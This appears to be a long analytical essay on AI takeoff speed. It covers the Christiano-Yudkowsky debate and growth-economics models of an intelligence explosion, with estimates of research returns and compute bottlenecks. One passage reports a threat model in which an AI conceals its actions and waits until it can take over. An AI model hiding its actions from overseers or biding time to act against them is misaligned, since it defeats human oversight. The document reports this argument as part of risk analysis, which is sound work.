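Yudkowsky's favourite recent example was Go. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best Go program was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and for flaws in the measurement, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. He thought this was possible because hardly anyone had invested in Go before, and a large, well-funded team had replaced individual programmers. He did not expect a similar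 gap in a field where many companies were already spending billions.

### Bombs, aeroplanes and chimpanzees

Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost every other important technology, while he thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Most inventions start out too crude to matter much, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and become important only after an industry has improved them. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Christiano thought it would have taken a few more years, and tens of billions more, to make the bomb significantly more destructive per dollar than existing weapons.

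Yudkowsky thought people could always find a precursor to a breakthrough in hindsight. Fermi's nuclear pile was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but at that point it was of little use to anyone. No earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value. He also argued that inventors often succeed with an approach slightly different from the ones everyone else is investing in, so a trillion-dollar AI industry might still miss the design that mattered until one team tried it.

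These examples show that having nearly all the ingredients of an invention doesn't guarantee nearly all of its effects, but not that the decisive step in AI will come from an unexpected direction. So far, the most capable systems have come from very well-funded companies using broadly similar methods, as Christiano predicted. But Yudkowsky's claim was about a system that doesn't exist yet, and he said he expected it to be unlike earlier technologies.

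Both men took the gap between humans and chimpanzees more seriously than any example from industry. Humans went from chipping stone tools to building nuclear power stations in very little evolutionary time. Christiano argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. An ability that isn't being selected for or deliberately improved can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

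Yudkowsky replied that the gap is also evidence about minds. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an ape, and the result could do physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which it had evolved to do. He concluded that there must be mind designs that a small change makes far more general, and that AI developers could come across one whatever they were trying to improve.

They also disagreed about what had changed. Christiano thought it was mostly brain size, along with more of the improvements primates had already been accumulating. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, large animals such as elephants or dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been a relatively smaller burden for them. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer connections between their neurons,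 and that intelligence may not have helped a dinosaur much. She asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly human intelligence should have evolved if size were the main cause, and Yudkowsky knew of no such calculation. She also noticed that his argument showed that brains had improved in design between dinosaurs and humans, but not that any major innovation separated humans from chimpanzees, as a sudden leap would require.

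### The Olympiad prediction

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost anything, including the income from AI coding tools, test scores, wages and the price of computing power. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky said events such as AlphaGo had refuted gradualists when Yudkowsky hadn't made different predictions in advance. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was mainly about the final stage. A bet on that stage was no use to him, because if he won, nobody would be alive to pay. Before that stage, he would usually extend existing trends, as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which.

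In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. The Olympiad gives school students six very hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he put the chance at less than 8% and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

Yudkowsky was right. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Christiano accepted the result.

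If the forecasts were 8% and 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of at most about 67%. If no AI had won gold, they should have given Christiano's view 52%. Even the shift to 67% is too large if the forecasts don't represent the two theories well, and Christiano said that neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

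The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because the forecast was mainly about how soon AI would become good at mathematics. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also said it would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on mathematical proofs and there was no trend to extend. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problem. That is what happened, since an AI reached only silver standard in 2024, and OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems in 2025 but not the last.

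### After deep learning

In 2008, people usually pictured a foom as a program that reads its own code, rewrites part of it and runs the better version. Deep learning has made this picture less realistic. A modern AI model's abilities depend on billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on huge amounts of data, and nobody knows how to make it more intelligent by editing a few of them directly. The code that people can read mostly trains and runs the model.

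An AI that wanted to improve itself would therefore have to work much as human researchers do, by thinking of a better training method, testing it on smaller models and then paying for a large training run. This could still produce an intelligence explosion if AI did the research fast enough. But each round would need time and a lot of computing hardware, so an AI couldn't do it in secret on a single computer.

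Hanson argued in *Foom Update* (2022) that recent AI progress was little evidence for foom. The new systems combined fairly simple designs with enormous amounts of data and had done essentially nothing to improve themselves. He added that the best systems were not far ahead of the second and third best. He still considered foom possible but unlikely.

Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite lesson from many of the same systems. He thought Hanson had been wrong to expect many specialised programs, because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could handle a wide variety of tasks. He was right that one general method had gone much further than Hanson expected, but several companies can copy such a method, so its success is not evidence that one project will leave the rest behind.

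The success of deep learning also changed Yudkowsky's account of how a leap might happen. In 2021 he described the dangerous system as the first to improve greatly with more computing power, the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first to pass a multiplication factor of 1. Only the last is about self-improvement. In the other two cases, human developers could produce the leap themselves, for instance by finding a design that worked and then running it on a hundred times as many chips.

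Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained this change in 2022. He said that the point of talking about recursive self-improvement had always been that a sufficiently intelligent AI would soon far surpass people, not to predict a program that starts out weak and rewrites itself. He still thought this was correct, but had come to think that people might stumble into building extremely powerful AI before it did much to improve itself.

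Christiano replied that this didn't address the main disagreement. Improving AI is one of many jobs that people do, so he saw no reason for AI to become superhuman at that job long before it was good at others. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. By the time AI had doubled the speed of that research, he expected similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere. He also pointed out that the AI systems then learning to program were using human styles and tools, whereas Yudkowsky had once imagined an AI with something like a special sense for code.

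Soares answered that his expectation of a leap didn't depend on self-improvement. He thought AI might cross a threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, and conceded that he and Yudkowsky might have confused this kind of threshold with one for self-improvement. His position is therefore harder to refute with evidence about automated research, but it depends more on the comparison with chimpanzees, which the 2021 conversations had left unresolved.

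The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and humanity will not survive. This claim does not depend on a foom and could be true whether AI took a week or ten years to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that everyone would still die even if Christiano was right about the years beforehand. Christiano, who was less pessimistic, agreed that the basic danger of AI with the wrong goals had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

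Speed matters more to the book's claim that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. In a slow takeoff, developers would have more time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. But those lessons would be of limited use if an AI that can take over behaves differently from one that can't. Yudkowsky thought it would, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything would act.

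## The mathematics of a self-improving research workforce

In 2008 Goetz asked Yudkowsky for equations with specific numbers. Most of the equations researchers now use come from growth economics, which had already studied the feedback between population and technology. In 1993, for example, the economist Michael Kremer found that the percentage growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over the last million years. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.

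### Jones's equation

In 1995 another economist, Charles Jones, proposed an equation for how research adds to a stock of technology, A:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times as many make progress about four times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by about 24% each time A doubles.

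If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because it had also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. That process is slow because people take decades to grow up and train. If the researchers were AI systems, a more efficient program could allow more of them to run almost immediately.

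### Replacing the researchers with software

Suppose AI does all the research. Let C be the compute available for it, and let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses that compute. If A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so:

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

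With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency supplies about 1.52 times as much effective research, while the next doubling needs about 1.32 times as much. The next doubling therefore takes 87% as long. If the two values are the other way round, it takes 15% longer:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
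| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| Thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 20 years |

A one-off increase in hardware changes the pace but not the exponent. If λ is 0.6, doubling C makes everything happen about 1.5 times as fast, and a process that was slowing down still slows down.

Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made much the same argument with faster chips. He also warns that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence, and says that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. Because AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency, he regards the model as something of a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if the extra copies are as useful as the equation assumes, and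 it could be too optimistic if they share blind spots or have to wait to run experiments.

### Two quantities called r

The literature uses the letter r for two different things. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it for the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

They show that if research input grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows r times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, so if research input grows by 10% a year, A eventually grows by about 15% a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the same idea in terms of doublings. If doubling the inputs doubles the output, r is 1, and if it quadruples the output, r is 2.

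Ord, however, writes r for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two quantities cross 1 together, when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ:

| λ | β | Returns to research effort, λ/β | Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Confusing it with the exponent in the growth equation can make a large difference. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity after about 3.4 years with an exponent of 1.5, but after about 7.7 years with a ratio of 1.5 and λ at 0.6.

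### Davidson's takeoff model

AI will probably do part of the research for some time before it does all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled this period for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

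Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the increase in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess was that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He had only thin evidence for these figures. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, a factor of 90,000. A comparison of human brain sizes and IQ scores suggested a factor of only about 100.

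The speed depends on better software, cheaper computing and higher spending. Davidson expected human investment alone to increase effective compute about threefold a year, which would cover the distance in eight years. A more detailed model with additional bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years. When he included AI's help with research and the economy, the estimate fell to five.

He calculated this help from the share of tasks, x, that AI has taken over. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies total output by at least 1/(1 − x). If AI labour is very plentiful, output could rise further, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. Davidson guessed that the most AI could achieve was 1/(1 − x)³:

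| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same formula applies to research, so automation speeds up AI progress most when it is nearly complete.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. When he assumed that human-level AI needed far less training compute, the median fell to 1.7 years.

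The model leaves out delays in deploying AI and shortages of training data, and assumes that AI improves smoothly. After allowing for these limitations, Davidson kept his median takeoff time at three years but widened his 80% range to 0.3 to 20 years. The longest takeoff in that range is more than 60 times the shortest, so the model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

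It also bears on the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but thought it could still be very fast. The typical doubling times in his model were:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
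| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

If these medians formed a single history, world output would roughly triple in the four years ending one year before full automation, and would not yet have doubled within any single year. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Davidson thought the figures showed world output growing too fast, because real businesses would need time to adopt the technology.

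He estimated that the approach to human-level AI would take three years, and expected the next step, to AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, to take less than one. Human researchers were already doubling software efficiency about once a year, and he thought AI would multiply their effort more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. The main ways the forecast could be wrong were that software research might have become much harder by then, or that progress might have to wait for large experiments and training runs lasting several months.

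### An explosion on fixed hardware

In 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that once AI had automated software research, progress would accelerate without new chip factories if r was above 1. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress alone would then keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several factors of ten.

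This removes the slowest part of the loop, but the researchers still need hardware for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, therefore models two inputs to software progress. AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software, while compute for experiments stays constant.

A fixed second input can turn acceleration into a slowdown. If research input is the square root of AI labour times the square root of experimental compute, doubling the labour with compute fixed raises research input by only 41%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The case for a software-driven explosion depends on how well more labour can make up for a shortage of experiments and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

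Eth and Davidson also considered how long each new model takes to train. AI might make training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. According to Ord, they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. In August 2026, he centred his own analysis on the length of each generation.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In models of the form dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the speed of growth is some other function of capability, f(A), the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is:

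t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If the total is finite, capability becomes infinite at time t*; otherwise it remains finite at all times, however fast it grows.

Growth at a speed of A log A, the doubly exponential form Kurzweil preferred, falls into the second group. On these equations alone, it would be only a special case, because the speed must stay above every multiple of A but below almost any power of A greater than 1. A little duplicated effort or extra difficulty could push it out of that range. Ord's stronger argument is that continuous equations misrepresent the loop.

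### The length of the loop

A continuous equation leaves out the time that each trip round the loop takes. Suppose that each trip takes a year and adds A² to capability. Starting from 1, capability goes:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the version with steps has only reached 2. The version with steps later becomes enormous, but it is always finite, because any number of years contains only finitely many trips and each adds a finite amount. This holds whenever trips have a minimum length, even one second.

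For capability to become infinite in finite time, the trips must therefore keep getting shorter. Ord proves that two conditions are both necessary and together sufficient:

1. The lengths of all the trips add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the trips add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many trips happen before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some fixed level no matter how many trips happen. If both hold, capability passes every level before a single finite date.

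A very large gain per trip can't make up for trips that shorten too slowly:

| Length of the nth trip, in years | Effect of the nth trip | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds A² | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1 | Yes, after 1 year |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Yes, after about 101 years |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1/2^n | No, the total gain never exceeds 1 |

Ord uses the second and fourth cases to show how sharp the threshold is, but they also show that it is a poor guide to danger. People living through these processes would have much more to fear from the second, which never reaches infinity, than from the fourth, which does. If A starts at 1 in the second case, it has 620 digits after four trips, which take about 25 months. In the fourth, A has gained only about 100 units after 64 years.

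The two kinds of growth can't be told apart by their doubling times either. In the series that reached 3,263,442, capability grew 1,807-fold in the fifth year, doubling every five weeks on average. The doubling time shrinks towards zero even though each step still takes a year.

A series of rising growth rates can be just as misleading. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This is faster than exponential, so someone using the power-law model might conclude that the measure would become infinite within a finite time. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in the first year and about 80-million-fold over two years, but it would never become infinite. Ord approximates the curve as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A power law fitted to the first two months would have predicted growth of about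 75% in the third, not 30%.

### The choice of scale

Ord's threshold for infinity is the same on a scale and on its logarithm, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The same isn't true of every pair of measures, since effective compute could rise without limit while broader ability levelled off. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited compute would be enough in fields where a program can't check the answers.

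He makes a similar point about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of task being measured, however long the task was, but it might still be unable to learn from experience as people do, or to solve harder problems of the same kind.

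Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in research input would plausibly lead to exponential growth in A eventually, since Jones's equation is appropriate if this holds. By this rule, the odds of winning at chess, or the computing power needed to play at a given level, are better measures than Elo ratings, which have risen only linearly. The rule helps researchers apply the equation consistently, but it can't establish whether the chosen quantity represents intelligence.

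### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord doubts that developers can shorten the loop indefinitely. A loop that involves replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, one that improves the main training process takes months, and one that rewrites the software around a model can take seconds. But the shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly rewrote its surrounding software would probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved.

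This is why he thinks acceleration might give way first to a very fast exponential and then to a plateau. Suppose the first trip takes 12 months and each trip raises capability by 50%. If each trip is 10% shorter than the last, capability becomes infinite after ten years. But if no trip can take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after about nine years and 24 trips, when capability is about 17,000 times its starting value. Capability then grows 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year, but it never becomes infinite.

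Growth could level off before it reaches the limit of possible intelligence. It might stop at the best that current kinds of chips or neural networks can do, when no suitable training data is left for some skills, or because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, and a plateau just above human ability would be much less dangerous than one far beyond it.

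### What remains of the danger

Ord's analysis is a good reason not to expect infinite capability on a calculable date. It has little effect on Davidson's three-year median, which is for a limited gain in capability. It casts more doubt on Davidson's suggestion that software might double in a month or less after AI reached human level. He and his colleagues later estimated that training a new model would take about three months, so improvements that needed one would have to wait that long, while more efficient ways of running an existing model could arrive sooner.

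Ord thinks that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. AI capabilities might advance too fast for safety research and public debate to keep up. Each new model might be so much more capable than the last that people would have little chance to learn from the problems of intermediate systems. An AI with the wrong goals could also deliberately pass them on to all its successors. At ten times the speed, a company three months behind its rival would be behind by as much progress as previously took two and a half years, which could help the leader widen its lead.

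He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their loops take, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A company can record how long a training run took much more easily than it can measure the growth exponent of intelligence.

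## Estimates of the returns to AI research and of its bottlenecks

If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, software progress would accelerate as long as the returns to research effort, r, stayed above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI in 2025. Its central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, doubling research effort eventually makes software 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient, and a twofold gain would be enough to keep progress steady.

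### Counting papers

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast research effort has grown and software has improved. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For software, they used existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given standard had fallen. Each estimate is an average over several years, so each field supplies only one data point. They therefore started with a very wide range of possible values for r and used Bayesian inference to narrow it.

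Erdil and colleagues had developed this method a year earlier and tried it on other kinds of software. The table gives central estimates of r, with 90% intervals in brackets (95% for chess):

| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38–2.71) |
| Language models | not estimated | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
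| Boolean satisfiability | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | not estimated |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | not estimated |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | not estimated |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the intervals are.

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024, and it is the only field with a central estimate below 1. However, effort was measured by the number of test games the project ran each day, not the number of people working on it, so the result may be a poor guide to the value of extra researchers.

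The chess data also provide a check on a common shortcut for estimating r, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which would make r about 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut works only if efficiency and effort have both settled into steady exponential growth. Nobody can check whether they have in the fields with one data point, where the Bayesian estimates are mostly close to the shortcut's results. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues got 1.44 with one method and 1.45 with the other.

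The estimate for the whole US economy had a more basic problem. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that the data could not rule out that effort had no effect on productivity. Anyone who applies the model to the whole economy has to assume an effect on other grounds.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers omits the computer vision work that inspired an idea used in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute. Each year from late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. This measure also omits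 some relevant work, because OpenAI learns from outside research. If academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI has, including it would raise r.

The most recent estimate is also close to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused on the compute needed to run AI, not to train it, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Tadepalli combined four sources to estimate that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, using the same shortcut that failed for chess. Cutting the estimate by 7% would put r below 1.

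### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1.40, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

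The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that AI researchers never run short of compute or data, never need a person's help and never have to wait for a training run. It also uses a λ above 1, although the usual model doesn't allow this, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and put more trust in the ratio of λ to β than in either number. But the speed-up depends on both:

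| r | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models) | 11 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 1.39 (the average Chan and colleagues used) | 17 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 5.5 years | 7.6 years | 12.6 years |

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, whereas full automation would probably cause a large initial jump in that pace by adding millions of AI researchers.

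### Beyond the range of past research

All these estimates are based on human researchers, whose numbers grew at a moderate pace. Economists designed the underlying model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion might multiply the research workforce by a thousand in a year. The model leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments and the fact that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so taken literally it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

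Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible, though he still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. In his alternative model, how much a large, sudden increase in research can achieve depends on how advanced the technology already is. This is more realistic but harder to estimate.

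Compute was also growing rapidly during the years that supplied the data. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, are worth much more at large scale, so part of the progress that these studies attribute to researchers may have come from more hardware. If so, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a single brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues list these biases without estimating their size, so it isn't clear whether the true value is higher or lower than the published ones.

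### Compute for experiments

If the supply of compute for experiments is fixed, AI progress could slow down rather than accelerate, unless AI researchers can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how much progress can speed up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and compute start out equally important, the ceiling is twofold for a σ of 0.5, fourfold for 0.67, 32-fold for 0.83 and 512-fold for 0.9. The ceiling also depends on the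 share of the research budget spent on compute. If that share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the 32-fold ceiling drops to about eightfold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It used data on staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should respond by using much more compute per person, and they did. Compute per employee rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute, which makes σ about 2.58 and suggests that compute would not be a serious bottleneck.

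The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to their company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if researchers can't do without such experiments. On this assumption, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

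More efficient software doesn't necessarily allow more useful experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of a fixed standard. But if each experiment has to resemble the newest model, and the developer has used the same improvement to make that model more advanced, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, because better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, the numbers of researchers and experiments would grow together, and an r above 1 would again be enough for acceleration, whatever the value of σ.

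If experiments don't get cheaper, the value of r needed for acceleration depends on σ:

| How well labour replaces compute | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderately (σ = 1), with compute two-thirds of research spending | r above 3 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | Ideas that get easier to find over time |

All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 3. The last requirement is even harder to meet, since meeting it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

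Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to choose between these cases. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The practical difference may still be modest, because with equal starting weights a σ of 0.89 allows a speed-up of about 300-fold before the ceiling.

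Experiments could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, which gives some support to those who expect an explosion. But only a few companies have enough hardware to run the tests at the largest scale.

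### Tasks that resist automation

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this problem with hardware as well as software. Progress in one kind of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

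This supports the view that some kind of explosion will happen, but it is weak evidence for a software-driven one, because the model's hardware and economic output also grow. Hardware may well be the stronger part of the feedback loop. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for greater chip production alone. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so it can't show how long the last tasks will take to automate.

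Tadepalli tries to measure the pace of automation from existing data. The ceiling on the speed-up has the same form as in Davidson's takeoff model, 1/(1 − x) raised to a power, where x is the share of tasks AI has taken over. With Tadepalli's exponent of 2.56, the ceiling is sixfold at 50% automation, about 370-fold at 90% and about 130,000-fold at 99%. An explosion therefore requires AI both to take over more tasks, which raises the ceiling, and to become cheaper to run, so that there is enough AI labour to approach it.

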